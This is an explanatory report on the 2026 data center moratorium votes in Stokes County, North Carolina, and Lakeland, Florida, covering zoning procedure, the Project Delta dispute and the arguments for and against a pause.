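# The 2026 data center moratorium votes in Stokes County, North Carolina, and Lakeland, Florida

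## The two votes and what a data center moratorium does

In the summer of 2026, Stokes County, North Carolina, and Lakeland, Florida, each voted on a moratorium, the legal term for a temporary pause, on applications for new data centers. On July 13, the Stokes County commissioners rejected a six-month moratorium that their planning board had recommended. Lakeland heard public comment on a twelve-month moratorium on July 6 and adopted it on August 3 by a vote of four to three.

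Each vote stemmed from one large proposal. In Stokes County, the developer Engineered Land Solutions wanted to build Project Delta, a campus on about 1,845 acres near Walnut Cove. WHQR's *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium* reported that the developer had already taken steps to reapply after losing an earlier approval. The county declined to pause even though that proposal was on its way back. Lakeland adopted its moratorium after Ryan Companies had withdrawn Project Swan, a proposed 600,000-square-foot data center, in June.

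### Data centers, hyperscale and megawatts

A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses equipment for storing, processing and sending digital information. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a range from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone hyperscale facility, but few people want a town council to regulate IT closets. Lakeland's ordinance, as LkldNow (2026) described it, distinguishes businesses by their main purpose. A hospital may add storage for its medical records during the pause, but a company that stores or processes information for outside customers may not open a new site.

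"Hyperscale" means very large, but there is no agreed minimum size. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* uses a minimum of 5,000 servers. Governments tend to set their thresholds in floor area or electricity instead, since those are easier to check from outside. Durham County, North Carolina, exempts data centers under 100,000 square feet from its pause if they also use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators. The hyperscale sites of Apple, Meta and Google easily exceed that size, according to WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026). Montgomery County, Maryland, set its threshold for a large data center at 25 megawatts, S&P Global (2026) reported. New York's governor chose 50 megawatts for a statewide pause on environmental permits, which Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) describes. A hyperscale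 site usually draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, sometimes more.

A megawatt is a million watts. It measures how much power a site draws at one time, not how much electricity it uses over a month. The largest single-meter customer of Lakeland Electric, the city-owned utility, is a complex belonging to the supermarket chain Publix that draws about 18 megawatts. A 50-megawatt data center would draw nearly three times as much. The utility's assistant general manager knew of only one existing data center on its system, and that one never reaches half a megawatt. Much of the dispute in Lakeland arose because the term "data center" covers buildings whose power demand differs a hundredfold.

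### What a pause stops and what it leaves alone

A developer normally files an application, staff review it, and staff or an elected board decides. A moratorium interrupts this process at the start, delaying applications without rejecting them. Charlotte stopped accepting, processing and approving applications for new data centers on June 8, 2026. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that the pauses across North Carolina block new rezoning requests as well as later permits. In 2025, DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause that also covered business licenses and certificates of occupancy. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* notes that the DeKalb resolution kept officials from denying applications as well as from granting them.

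A moratorium usually exempts projects that are far enough along. In Charlotte, existing data centers keep running and builders may finish whatever the city approved before June 8. North Carolina law requires much of this. Adam Lovelady of the University of North Carolina's School of Government lists the exemptions in *Hit the Pause Button* (2023). They cover projects with a valid building permit, projects whose application for a special use permit (permission for a use that needs individual review) the government has accepted as complete, and projects with a vested right. A vested right is a developer's legal right to finish a project under the rules in force at an earlier stage. A county can override these exemptions only if there is an imminent threat to public health or safety.

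Moratoriums in other places cover different projects. Montgomery County's pause applies to every large project without a building permit, however long the developer has been planning it. Lakeland lets existing data centers operate but not expand, and its pause also applies to sites outside the city limits if their developers want city utility service.

Timing therefore matters, which helps explain a finding from October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported on a project-by-project audit of planned data centers by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with a moratorium, the firm expected delays to only about 2.3 gigawatts, spread over three projects. Most of the moratoriums missed the site, the permit or the timeline of the planned projects. The figure leaves out a state-level pause in Texas,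 and an audit of planned projects would miss any that developers moved elsewhere before filing. Still, the existence of a moratorium is weak evidence that anyone has stopped building.

A moratorium is also temporary. In North Carolina, the ordinance must give an end date and explain why the government needs that long, describe the problem and the alternatives officials considered, list the approvals it covers, and set out a schedule of work for the period. Lengths vary widely. Ypsilanti, Michigan, adopted 60 days, while Harvey County, Kansas, paused in January 2026 until the end of 2028. Governments can also extend a moratorium. Charlotte began with 150 days and in October extended its pause to as late as October 18, 2027, which could bring the total to more than sixteen months. North Carolina allows an extension only if the government has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised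 and new facts justify more time, though what counts as "new facts" is open to argument.

### Bans, denials and permanent standards

News reports often call a moratorium a ban. When the town of Mooresville, North Carolina, approved a twelve-month moratorium in November 2026, WSOC-TV's headline was *Mooresville approves 12-month ban on new data centers* (2026). Permanent bans are rare. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported in August that the National League of Cities, an association of municipal governments, had found three, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri.

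A temporary moratorium can lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. But Groton does not seem to be typical. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most local moratoriums were pauses while officials wrote development standards.

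Denying a project is narrower than a moratorium because it settles only one application for one site. If the Stokes County commissioners had turned down Project Delta, another developer could have applied for a different parcel the next week under the same rules. A moratorium covers every applicant of the kind it names, and officials can impose it without judging any individual application.

Permanent standards govern where data centers may go and what they must do about noise, water or power. A moratorium gives officials time to write these standards, but they can also write them without one. Sanford and Lee County in North Carolina updated their rules after concluding that a moratorium would create a "legal quagmire". The National League of Cities counted at least 28 city and county governments that had passed data center ordinances, some of which changed zoning and development law.

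Zoning law gives a local government several ways to make such changes, and three terms come up constantly:

- **Rezoning** changes which uses the rules allow on a particular piece of land. In January 2026 the Stokes County commissioners approved a zoning change to make way for Project Delta, though it did not survive a legal challenge.
- A **text amendment** changes the wording of the zoning rules themselves, for the whole county or city. Lakeland's development code does not list data centers as an allowed use; adding a definition and naming the districts where they may go would be a text amendment.
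- **Conditional zoning** is rezoning tied to a specific project and to agreed conditions. A board might rezone a farm for one data center on condition that the developer keeps noise at the property line below a set level.

A typical moratorium holds back requests for rezoning, conditional or otherwise, while officials work on a text amendment.

### Who decides

In Stokes County, an appointed planning board studies land-use questions and advises the five elected commissioners, who make the decisions. The commissioners overruled the board twice in 2026. In January they approved the zoning change for Project Delta against its recommendation, and in July they rejected the moratorium the board wanted.

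Seven elected commissioners, including the mayor, made Lakeland's decision. Staff review applications and draft the permanent rules, and the city attorney advises on what the law allows. City Attorney Palmer Davis told the commissioners that staff already considered data centers prohibited because the code does not list them, and that a moratorium would strengthen that position. The acting head of Lakeland Electric also supported the pause, but three commissioners voted against it.

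*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia, which found that voters favored tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local data center measures decided by November 4, 2026. Those 46 results include rejections of proposals to encourage development as well as approvals of new restrictions, so not all of them were votes for a moratorium. Still, they suggest that the Stokes County commissioners were out of step with voters in the places that held such ballots.

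### How common pauses had become

Mooresville's vote on November 2, 2026, brought the number of North Carolina municipalities that had adopted data center moratoriums to 57, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026), which credited the count to the television station WJZY. In late August, *Carolina Journal* had reported more than 30 local governments since February. The two outlets may have counted differently, and a tally of moratoriums adopted can include some that have since expired, but the upward trend is clear.

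A fair national figure is nearly 500 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban as of early October, from KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Other totals vary widely, partly because people count different things. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited more than 530 local laws in August, a number from the news site Heatmap that includes laws restricting data centers without halting them. A Bipartisan Policy Center report in late July identified only 54 local moratoriums. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to pass a moratorium or ban, but its list was not exhaustive.

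The League's tracker lists very few proposed moratoriums that failed, including those in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas. Trackers probably miss some proposals that die quietly in committee, so the actual failure rate is likely higher. Even so, local governments that voted on a moratorium in 2026 usually passed it, which makes the defeat in Stokes County and the one-vote margin in Lakeland worth explaining.

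### The arguments against a pause

Opponents in these two places and elsewhere have made five main arguments against a moratorium. The first is that a pause is unnecessary. Stokes County commissioner Sonya Cox said the board did not need a formal one and would not rush its decisions on future proposals. The second is that a pause costs revenue, because developers facing an uncertain wait may take their investment, and the taxes on it, to a competing jurisdiction. The third is that it invites lawsuits. In one, the developer Eco TIP (2026) argues that Chatham County, North Carolina, broke state law in adopting its moratorium. The fourth is that local governments may lack the power to pause at all. Some officials have this doubt, and it is reasonable in states such as Pennsylvania, whose supreme court held in 2001 that the power to zone does not necessarily include the power to suspend zoning.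 The fifth is that a pause covers too much. All three Lakeland commissioners who voted no while saying they wanted some kind of pause made this complaint.

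## How the six-month pause reached the Stokes County commissioners and lost

Residents of Stokes County were asking for a moratorium before the commissioners had voted on anything. *Project Delta*, a campaign page that the environmental nonprofit Clean Water for North Carolina had online by December 2025, lists a moratorium among residents' requests, along with denial of the rezoning. The moratorium didn't reach a vote for another seven months. In late January, just after Project Delta was approved, petitioners wanted a pause on later projects. By July the project no longer had that approval, so a pause would have delayed Project Delta itself.

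### The first approval

The planning board first advised the commissioners to deny Project Delta in December 2025, according to *Planning board again recommends denial of Stokes data center* (Laissle, 2026). The board did not oppose data centers in general. Petitioners on the organizing site Action Network complained that it had recommended adding data centers to the county's zoning rules, with conditions they thought were weak.

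The county's planning director, Eric Nance, disagreed with the board about the rezoning. Business North Carolina's *Charlotte group's data center plan wins Stokes County rezoning* (2026) reported that he thought the project fit the economic development goals in the county's 2035 land-use plan. Clean Water for North Carolina cited the same plan against the project, because it marks the area for low-density housing and conservation. Both readings may be accurate, since a long-range plan can set a countywide goal that conflicts with its own map. The commissioners then have to decide which matters more.

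On January 12, 2026, the commissioners sided with Nance, three to two, with Sonya Cox, Rick Morris and Keith Wood in the majority. A later draft resolution describes two actions the board took that night (Stokes County Board of Commissioners, 2026). One was a text amendment that defined "data centers" and permitted them in the county's heavy manufacturing conditional zoning district. The other rezoned the 1,844.9 acres of Project Delta land from residential-agricultural to that district.

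The land belonged to companies controlled by David Couch, a real estate developer from a neighboring county. Inside Climate News reported that one of them had earlier proposed a 633-acre solar farm on the property and sued the county after the commissioners rejected it. Before the January vote, Morris called the prospect of a solar farm there "a tragedy" and an eyesore that would bring in no revenue. Morris, at least, may have been comparing the data center with a solar farm, while most opponents seem to have been comparing it with farmland.

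More than 100 people packed the commissioners' chambers, with an overflow crowd on the third floor and about 100 more outside, whose chants could be heard on the livestream. All three members of the majority talked about money, directly or indirectly. *Stokes County approves data center rezoning after heated meeting* (Laissle, 2026) reports that Cox presented the vote as a sacrifice the county had to make for better services.

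### The lawsuit and the voided approval

Thirteen residents and four nonprofits sued the county on March 12. The nonprofits were the National Hairston Clan, which represents descendants of people enslaved on a plantation in the area; the Dan River Basin Association; CleanAIRE NC, an air quality group; and 7 Directions of Service, an Indigenous-led group. Two legal nonprofits, the Southern Coalition for Social Justice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, represented them.

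Southern Coalition for Social Justice's *Community Groups, Residents File Lawsuit Over Stokes County Data Center Rezoning* (2026) summarizes the complaint. The plaintiffs claimed that the county had not given proper notice of the zoning changes. More broadly, they claimed that the commissioners had never seriously assessed how the project would affect noise, air, water and burial sites, and had relied on the developer's revenue figures. The commissioners had voted before anyone named a company to operate the data center.

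The Inside Climate News report makes the complaint of carelessness easier to believe. The rezoning request listed four parcels, but Couch's company owned only three. The fourth included the three-acre home of John Wayne Fulks. The commissioners rezoned it for heavy industry without his permission, and nobody at the county had checked who owned it.

The county at first declined to discuss the allegations. Its statement in *Northern Piedmont neighbors push against data center* (White, 2026) expressed only a commitment to transparency and fair process. On April 13, the commissioners voted to void both January actions. "It was an oversight," County Manager Jeff Sanborn said in WHQR's *Stokes County voids data center rezoning after lawsuit*, adding that the county had missed the legal deadlines for notifying residents. The draft resolution describes the failure as inadvertent, but county lawyers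 had advised that even an accidental failure made the January decisions void from the beginning.

The county conceded only the claim about notice. No court had decided whether the commissioners needed to study noise or graves before rezoning the land, and the lawsuit was still pending in July. The developer, Engineered Land Solutions, could also reapply, and its chief executive, Drew Nations, said at once that it would.

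### A second process in two parts

In January the commissioners had changed the rules and approved Project Delta on the same night. After April the county separated the two decisions. In the first process it would decide whether the zoning ordinance should allow data centers at all, and in the second it would consider Project Delta's new application. The Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026) gives this sequence in a chronology for residents.

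County staff prepared the rule changes as a package of text amendments lettered A to S. WHQR's *Stokes County seeks public input on data center zoning regulations* (2026) reported in early June that the planning board would consider a formal definition of data centers and changes to how the county reviews them. The board was due to hold a public hearing on June 9. Stokes County's *Public hearing on zoning ordinance text amendments postponed* (2026) announced that the county, understandably cautious after the embarrassment in April, had canceled that hearing to give people more time to inspect the documents.

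Engineered Land Solutions held information sessions for residents on June 4 and July 8 without waiting for the outcome. The county requires these sessions before a developer can apply for rezoning, so by early July the company was close to filing an application for a use that the ordinance did not yet list.

That meant a moratorium could now affect Project Delta. On January 28, *Petition for Moratorium on ALL Data Center Development in Stokes County, NC* had said that a pause would not shut the project down because the commissioners had already approved it. In July the project had no approval and no pending application. North Carolina law shields projects that are far enough along from a moratorium, and nothing suggests that Project Delta still qualified.

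The planning board met on July 9 and voted six to one to recommend a six-month moratorium. Members said the county needed more time to study residents' environmental and safety concerns, according to WHQR's *Stokes planning board backs pause on data center development*. The board's chair, Ronnie Tilley, described sitting on the back porch the day before, listening to birds and distant thunder, and said how special the county was. Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026) reported in a press release that Tilley's list of what the county should require first included regular testing for pollution and contamination, fire safety, projections and monitoring of water consumption, and safe storage of generator fuel.

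### The case for the pause

Supporters mainly argued that Stokes County should set countywide standards for data centers before inviting applications. Conditional zoning lets commissioners attach conditions to each project they approve, but they have to know what to ask for, and they are bargaining with a developer who understands the business much better than they do. Countywide standards give them a minimum to start from, and supporters said the county had none for data centers. Chad Bailey, a Walnut Cove resident whose ancestors were enslaved on the Project Delta site, said in a statement for the July 13 meeting, "It opens the door before the county has decided what will be required."

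Noise is one example of why a written standard might matter. Nations had told the commissioners in January that the data center would not exceed 70 decibels, about as loud as a dishwasher. Inside Climate News noted that this is also the maximum safe level, averaged over 24 hours, according to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency. Because a data center runs day and night, a site could keep Nations's promise and still be at that maximum all the time. Whether neighbors could live with the noise depends heavily on whether the county measures the 70 decibels beside a generator or on somebody's porch, and a written standard would set the location.

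Project Delta's generators were a concern in themselves. The site would run on them, probably burning natural gas, until it could connect to Duke Energy's grid, and nobody could say how long that would take. Setbacks (minimum distances between buildings and property lines), fuel storage and emergency response matter more if a site makes its own power for years. In its release after the July vote, Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026) said the county's new rules failed to cover setbacks, generators, water use and fire safety, among other subjects. The coalition was suing the county, so its judgment that the noise limits were also inadequate deserves some caution, but its claim that the rules omit setbacks is easy to check against their text.

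Supporters also argued that the county did not know what was buried on the site, which includes part of Upper Sauratown, a village where Saura people lived from the fifteenth century. In 1972 a teenage boy found a Native woman's grave near the river. Forensic scientists estimated that she had died in her late teens or early twenties, probably in the early 1700s. Robert Hairston, who chairs the board of the National Hairston Clan, said the family's ancestors are also buried on the site. White's report shows a cemetery on the property at Baileytown, a historically Black neighborhood.

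Nations partly answered this concern by promising not to build on about 900 acres of floodplain, roughly half the property, where archaeologists have found Native burial grounds. That concession protects the land where people already know to look, but supporters of the pause were mostly worried about the rest. The January petitioners said that nobody had completed an archaeological survey. Bailey objected that the proposed amendment would not require a developer to identify historic or sacred sites before the county allowed a data center on the land. This argument for a pause seems the hardest to answer with a promise to fix problems later, because a burial ground cannot be restored once it has been graded.

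The Dan River came up constantly, and the evidence about it is more mixed. Nations said the project would take no cooling water from the river and would recycle water from elsewhere in a closed loop. The January petitioners replied that a Microsoft data center in Arizona with "closed-loop" cooling had used 1.83 billion gallons in a year, 50 to 100 times what the developer promised. Their arithmetic is right, but they gave no source for the Arizona figure and no reason to think the two sites were similar in size or design.

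The river's history probably did more to persuade people. The Southern Coalition for Social Justice's *The Hairston Clan, et al. v. Stokes County* (2026) describes a 2014 coal ash spill into the Dan River and how building Duke Energy's Belews Creek power plant effectively wiped out Little Egypt, a Black farming community. This history explains why residents near Walnut Cove were unwilling to trust a company's assurances, though it doesn't show that a data center would pollute the river.

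*Protect Stokes County! Reject Project Delta!*, a petition that residents started on July 7, made a better argument about water. People living near a Meta data center in Morgan County, Georgia, had reported muddy and sometimes unusable well water after construction began. Meta denied responsibility, and the cause remains unresolved. The petitioners concluded that Stokes County should test its own wells before anybody breaks ground. Those tests would be useful even if Meta did nothing wrong. Without them, a homeowner with bad water can't show that a data center caused it, and an innocent company would have trouble proving that it didn't.

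Six months would probably have been long enough to write rules on setbacks or fuel storage, since other local governments had already passed data center ordinances that staff could borrow from. A proper archaeological survey of nearly three square miles might well take longer, although the county could have used the time to write a rule requiring developers to pay for one. The July petitioners wanted much more than the planning board did. They asked for a moratorium until the state or federal government had comprehensive regulations, and for independent studies of a dozen subjects from stormwater to decommissioning. North Carolina law requires a moratorium to have an end date, and the petitioners' version had none. The commissioners could have accepted the planning board's six-month pause without agreeing to the petition.

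### Opposition in a Republican county

The dispute did not follow party lines. Donald Trump won Stokes County by nearly 60 percentage points in 2024 and carried all 18 precincts, according to *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance* (Skibell, 2026). All five commissioners were Republicans. The project's opponents included environmental advocates, property owners, Native American groups, and descendants of both the people enslaved in the area and the plantation owners. "In this, we're united," resident Cindi Olofsson told the commissioners on July 13, after saying that the people in the room would spend the evening arguing about almost any other issue.

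Crowded meetings are weak evidence of what a whole county thinks, because people who are content tend to stay home. Anne Harvey David, who told Skibell the opposition was "fully bipartisan", represents the plaintiffs. The petitions are somewhat better evidence, though signing takes little effort and some signers may live elsewhere. WHQR reported that thousands of people had signed one against the project, in a county of about 45,000.

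The Republican primary in March is harder to dismiss. Both incumbent commissioners on the ballot lost, less than two months after the rezoning vote, and Morris came last of eight candidates. Residents interviewed for *Data center approval looms over Stokes County primary results* (Laissle, 2026) gave the data center as the reason. Those are only a few interviews, and voters can turn on incumbents for many reasons, but nobody seems to have offered another explanation for Morris's very bad result.

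Stokes County had passed a moratorium before. In 2015 an earlier board of commissioners, also all Republican, voted unanimously to ban fracking, which uses pressurized fluid to break up rock and release natural gas, for three years. That was six times as long as the pause the planning board wanted in 2026. By July 2026, nearby Davie and Surry counties and the town of Mayodan also had data center moratoriums. Republicans in that part of North Carolina have sometimes paused development, so a general refusal to do so does not explain why three commissioners voted no.

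### The meeting of July 13

The commissioners took up the recommendation four days after the planning board made it, and the meeting was overflowing again. The public radio station WFDD reported that speaker after speaker in the public comment period urged the commissioners to adopt the moratorium, and the Southern Coalition for Social Justice said that every commenter supported it. David told the commissioners that a brief pause was "the only reasonable course of action" with a technology so new and disruptive.

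The board voted three to two to adopt the text amendments and reject the pause, according to the coalition, with the same commissioners on each side as in January. That would put Cox, Morris and Wood in the majority again. (The coalition's release places the meeting on a Tuesday. July 13 was a Monday, which is also the day the group gave when it announced the meeting.)

It is not clear whether the commissioners voted on the moratorium separately. WFDD reported that they "voted to reject" the pause, which suggests a separate vote. The coalition reported a single three-to-two tally for approving the amendments and rejecting the moratorium, which would also fit a single motion to adopt the amendments without acting on the moratorium recommendation. If there was only one motion, the two who voted no may have been objecting to the amendments, the lack of a pause, or both, and the tally doesn't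 show how many commissioners would have supported a six-month pause on its own.

The coalition wrote that the commissioners rejected the moratorium "without debate", but WFDD reported that Cox explained she considered a formal pause unnecessary. Both accounts can be true if no one argued with her. There is no sign that the majority answered the planning board's list of missing standards item by item.

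The timing may also have mattered. A six-month pause starting July 13 would have lasted into January 2027, past the November election. Morris, who had voted for Project Delta, had already lost the primary and would probably have left the board before the pause ended. A moratorium could therefore have left the decision on the project to a different set of commissioners, including his elected successor. That effect is fairly safe to infer, but whether it motivated anyone's vote is a guess, since neither WFDD nor the coalition reported anyone raising it at the meeting.

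### What the text amendments allow and require

The amendments allow data centers in the county's M-2 heavy manufacturing conditional zoning districts. A developer who wants to build one on land zoned for something else, as the Project Delta land was, must ask the county to rezone the land to that district.

Stokes County described the steps for a conditional rezoning in its notice of a later hearing on Project Delta. The planning board reviews and comments on the application. The county publishes notice for two successive weeks, writes to the owners of the land and of every adjoining parcel, and posts a sign at or near the property. After a public hearing, the commissioners approve the request, deny it, or approve it with changed conditions. They must also state whether the rezoning is consistent with the county's 2035 plan and why it is reasonable. State law requires most of these steps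 for any conditional rezoning, so the amendments did not create them specifically for data centers.

The coalition said that the vote opened the entire county to hyperscale data centers "for the first time". This was true in that landowners anywhere in the county could now apply, but none of them could build without a further vote, as the coalition acknowledged in the same release.

Accounts also differ on what the commissioners did in January. The coalition said that the January amendment allowed data centers "as a matter of right", meaning without a vote on each project, and Inside Climate News reported that about a dozen other properties could get them with no public notice or hearing. But according to the county's draft resolution, the January amendment also added data centers to the heavy manufacturing *conditional* zoning district. The coalition may have meant land already in that district,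 where a newly permitted use might not need another rezoning. If the resolution is accurate, though, the commissioners adopted much the same permission in July as in January, this time with more careful notice.

The amendments' other requirements are less certain. Stokes County (2026) summarized the package in its notice for the planning board's rescheduled meeting. Many of the changes were routine, such as correcting terms and bringing the ordinance into line with Chapter 160D, the state's planning and zoning law. The package also included the new definition of a data center, updated procedures for conditional zoning, and standards for the M-2 district. A companion document proposed a new section 92.5 with operating standards on noise, vibration, air quality, lighting, electromagnetic interference and stormwater.

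These standards would apply throughout the heavy manufacturing district, so data centers and factories there would both have to meet them. If the commissioners adopted section 92.5 with the rest, the county had some rules on noise and air, though the coalition complained that the noise rules were too weak. The county's summary does not mention fire safety, generator fuel, water consumption or historic sites. Tilley and Bailey had asked the county to fill those gaps, so the supporters seem to have been right that the rules were incomplete.

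The commissioners could have adopted the amendments' definition and general standards in July, then paused applications until January while staff wrote the rest. Instead, the new permission took effect with no waiting period. Engineered Land Solutions filed its application the following week (WHQR, *Stokes data center developer submits new rezoning application*, 2026), and the commissioners approved the project on September 14 (Laissle, *Stokes County votes clear the way for massive, controversial data center*, 2026).

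## The argument that a pause is unnecessary because every project needs its own vote

At the July 13 meeting, Commissioner Sonya Cox said that Stokes County did not need a formal pause and that the board would not let anyone rush its decisions on future proposals. WHQR's summary of her reasoning is a single sentence, but the zoning amendments that the board adopted that night fill in most of what is missing. Spelled out, the argument probably runs as follows:

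1. Nobody can build a data center in Stokes County unless the commissioners approve a conditional rezoning for that particular project.
2. The commissioners can take as long as they like over that vote.
3. They can attach whatever conditions the project needs.
4. A pause would only give the county time to study data centers and decide what to require of them.
5. Therefore, a pause would add nothing that the commissioners do not already have.

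Most of this is at least roughly true, but the argument only describes the commissioners' powers, and the planning board and the residents were worried about how the commissioners would use them.

### A separate vote can stop a project

Even opponents of Project Delta agreed that it would need its own approval, as the Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026) told residents after the July decision.

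A vote on an individual project can certainly keep a data center out. In Forsyth County, just south of Stokes, for example, developers wanted to rezone about 129 acres across from the town hall in Rural Hall for a hyperscale campus called Project Iron Spur. The county's planning board recommended against it, also in June. One member, Lindsey Schwab, accepted that the county desperately needed the revenue from a $3 billion investment, but she objected that the proposal conflicted with the county's land-use plan. The plan recommends minimizing the effects of industrial development on surrounding communities, according to WFAE's *Planning Board recommends denying rezoning for proposed Rural Hall data center* (2026).

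The Forsyth commissioners then rejected the rezoning, five to two, with no moratorium in force. WFAE's *Forsyth Commission votes down Rural Hall data center proposal* reported that overwhelming opposition drove many of the commissioners' decisions. Commissioner Gray Wilson did not think the board should "cram it down everybody's throat". The vote is evidence against the claim that a county needs a moratorium to protect itself from an unwanted data center.

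In Stokes County, too, the planning board advised denial, residents packed the hearings, and the developer promised a great deal of money, but the commissioners voted the other way. The sites were different, and a campus across the street from a town hall is probably easier to refuse than one in the countryside. Still, the main difference seems to have been the commissioners.

A separate vote therefore protects residents only as far as they can trust the people voting. Stokes County residents had little confidence in their commissioners, with good reason. A majority of the commissioners had approved Project Delta in January before anyone at the county checked who owned all the land. One of that majority, Rick Morris, had since lost his primary, so he no longer had to worry that voters would punish him for getting the second decision wrong.

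Forsyth County's commissioners said they were not against data centers but needed to determine where they would be most appropriate. Their vote to turn down Project Iron Spur did not settle that question. Officials often use a moratorium to answer it, but the commissioners later declined to adopt one. Residents had spent six months on the dispute over this one site and sent more than 400 emails, and they will have to do it again if another developer proposes a campus two miles away.

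The project remained a political issue after the county denied the rezoning. In November, after a year of controversy, Rural Hall voters unseated their mayor and a council member, as Laissle reported in *Rural Hall voters unseat mayor, council member after data center dispute* (2026), even though the county had made the rezoning decision.

### How long the commissioners took

Cox was right that nothing obvious forced the board to hurry. The county's notice for the Project Delta hearing set no deadline for a decision and said only that the commissioners would deliberate and vote at a later meeting.

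Engineered Land Solutions filed its new application on July 20, a week after the commissioners refused the pause. On August 13, the planning board voted five to two to recommend denial. The commissioners held their public hearing on September 8 and approved the project on September 14, eight weeks after the application arrived and nine weeks after Cox said a pause was unnecessary. A six-month pause would still have had four months left.

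Eight weeks is quick for a project of this size. Forsyth County took six months over a site about one-fourteenth as large.

The commissioners may not have needed another six months to reach a view, because they had seen most of the proposal before. The planning board first considered Project Delta in December 2025, the acreage had barely changed since then, and the county had been arguing about the project for nine months by the final vote. The planning board had also followed much of the debate, but in July its members still thought the county had more to learn.

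Stokes County did take some care over the September hearing. It promised to post the materials online at least ten days beforehand and to identify any later changes. It set aside three hours for public comment, enough for about 60 speakers at three minutes each. It also said that the commissioners would not deliberate or vote that night.

These "procedural safeguards" are the closest the county came to formalizing Cox's promise, but according to the notice, they were voluntary and not legally binding, except where another law required them. Breaking one would not by itself affect the validity of a decision. As promised, the commissioners did not vote on the night of the hearing. They voted six days later.

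A moratorium would have bound the commissioners more tightly, though not completely. Three commissioners could adopt an ordinance in July and three could repeal it in September, but they would have had to do so openly and explain why the study they had ordered was no longer worth finishing. They could approve an application a little sooner than people expected without having to give such an explanation.

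### What the commissioners could require

The county's notice said that the commissioners could approve the rezoning with modified conditions, but North Carolina law allows this for a conditional rezoning only if the applicant consents to the conditions in writing. The commissioners can refuse the rezoning until the applicant agrees to their terms.

The power to reject each project gives a board a lot of leverage if the developer believes the board might use it. Engineered Land Solutions had won approval in January from a majority that voted in July to open the zoning rules to data centers. It had little reason to think those commissioners would reject the project over an air monitor. A board gets better terms when it seems willing to walk away, and a moratorium is one way to signal that.

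The planning board tried to help. Laissle reported that members prepared for the commissioners to overrule them again by outlining a dozen safeguards in case the project went ahead. Three of them give an idea of how much conditions can do:

- Continuous air quality monitoring at the site is easy to write into an approval and fairly easy to check. It would tell neighbors what they were breathing, but a monitor does not limit what the generators put out. The county would need a separate condition for that.
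- Protecting the Dan River from contaminated wastewater is harder, since state and federal regulators handle most discharge permits. A county can still ask a developer to promise more than the permit demands.
- An agreement to limit increases in residents' electricity rates is the most doubtful. State regulators set Duke Energy's rates, so neither the county nor the developer could promise to hold them down. The developer could perhaps offer to pay some of the difference.

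A moratorium would not have given the county power over electricity rates either, so it would not have strengthened the weakest of these safeguards. But it might have given officials time to find out which promises were worth asking for.

Case-by-case review has an advantage over general rules because conditions can fit the site. A countywide standard would not mention the cemetery at Baileytown or the floodplain along the river, but the county could require a boundary around both as a condition for Project Delta.

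Written standards can also weaken a board's position. A developer who has met every published requirement will ask why the county is still refusing, and some commissioners will find that hard to answer. A board that decides each project on its merits has more freedom to say no. This is probably the best argument for Cox's view, though it fits poorly with the majority's record of voting yes.

The dozen safeguards also came late and were narrow. In July the planning board had wanted six months to research and develop protective standards for all future proposals, according to the Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026). In August it was instead advising on a single application, with a decision a month away. Any safeguards the commissioners adopted would apply only to Project Delta, so the next developer could start negotiating from the July rules.

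### What a pause would have added

Even if the commissioners have all the powers Cox assumed, a pause could still add something, because it matters when they use those powers.

Suppose a county is deciding how far a data center should be from the nearest house. With no application pending, officials can pick a distance based on noise measurements and what other counties have done. Once an application is in, everybody knows which distances would force the developer to redraw the site plan. Commissioners will then be tempted to choose a distance based on whether they favor the project, rather than on how far a data center should be from a house.

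It was already a bit late in Stokes County to write rules without a particular project in mind. Engineered Land Solutions had held both of its information sessions by July 13, so even if a moratorium had kept the application from coming before the county, anyone writing a setback rule would have known about Project Delta. Even so, the planning board seems to have separated the question of a pause from the question of the project. It voted six to one for the pause and five to two against the project. If the same seven members voted both times, at least one of them wanted the county to wait but was willing to let Project Delta go ahead.

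A pause can also suspend the deadline that some states set for local governments to decide an application. Without a pause, a county that receives an application before its rules are ready may have to decide it under bad rules. This argument is much weaker in Stokes County, where the commissioners could have postponed the vote without adopting anything.

Negotiating with each applicant separately can also be unfair to developers. The first may get easier terms than the second because the commissioners were still learning, or because they needed the money more that year. Residents near the first site then have to live with the weaker terms. Common standards give every site the same minimum. In July, though, only one known developer had a project ready to file, so a pause that treated all applicants equally on paper would in practice have held up one company, Engineered Land Solutions, which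 could reasonably have complained.

These benefits come from the work that officials do during a pause, and a county that adopts a moratorium and then does nothing has only delayed the argument. Cox could have had most of the benefits without a moratorium if the board had asked staff to finish the missing standards and declined to schedule a hearing on Project Delta until the standards were done. That would have been a good way to show that a formal pause was unnecessary, but the county scheduled the hearing for September 8.

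### The September approval and the new lawsuit

The September decision was another three-to-two vote, as Laissle reported in *Inside Stokes County's latest vote on the Project Delta data center* (2026). The residents who spoke just before the vote all opposed the project. The commissioners who voted for it cited potential new tax revenue of millions of dollars, according to Laissle. The vote was the third time in 2026 that the commissioners had gone against their planning board on data centers.

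Revenue had also been the main reason in January. The commissioners were entitled to find it convincing both times, and the second review may have improved the project for its neighbors. But the margin and the main reason were the same in both votes, so the second outcome probably depended little on what the commissioners learned in between.

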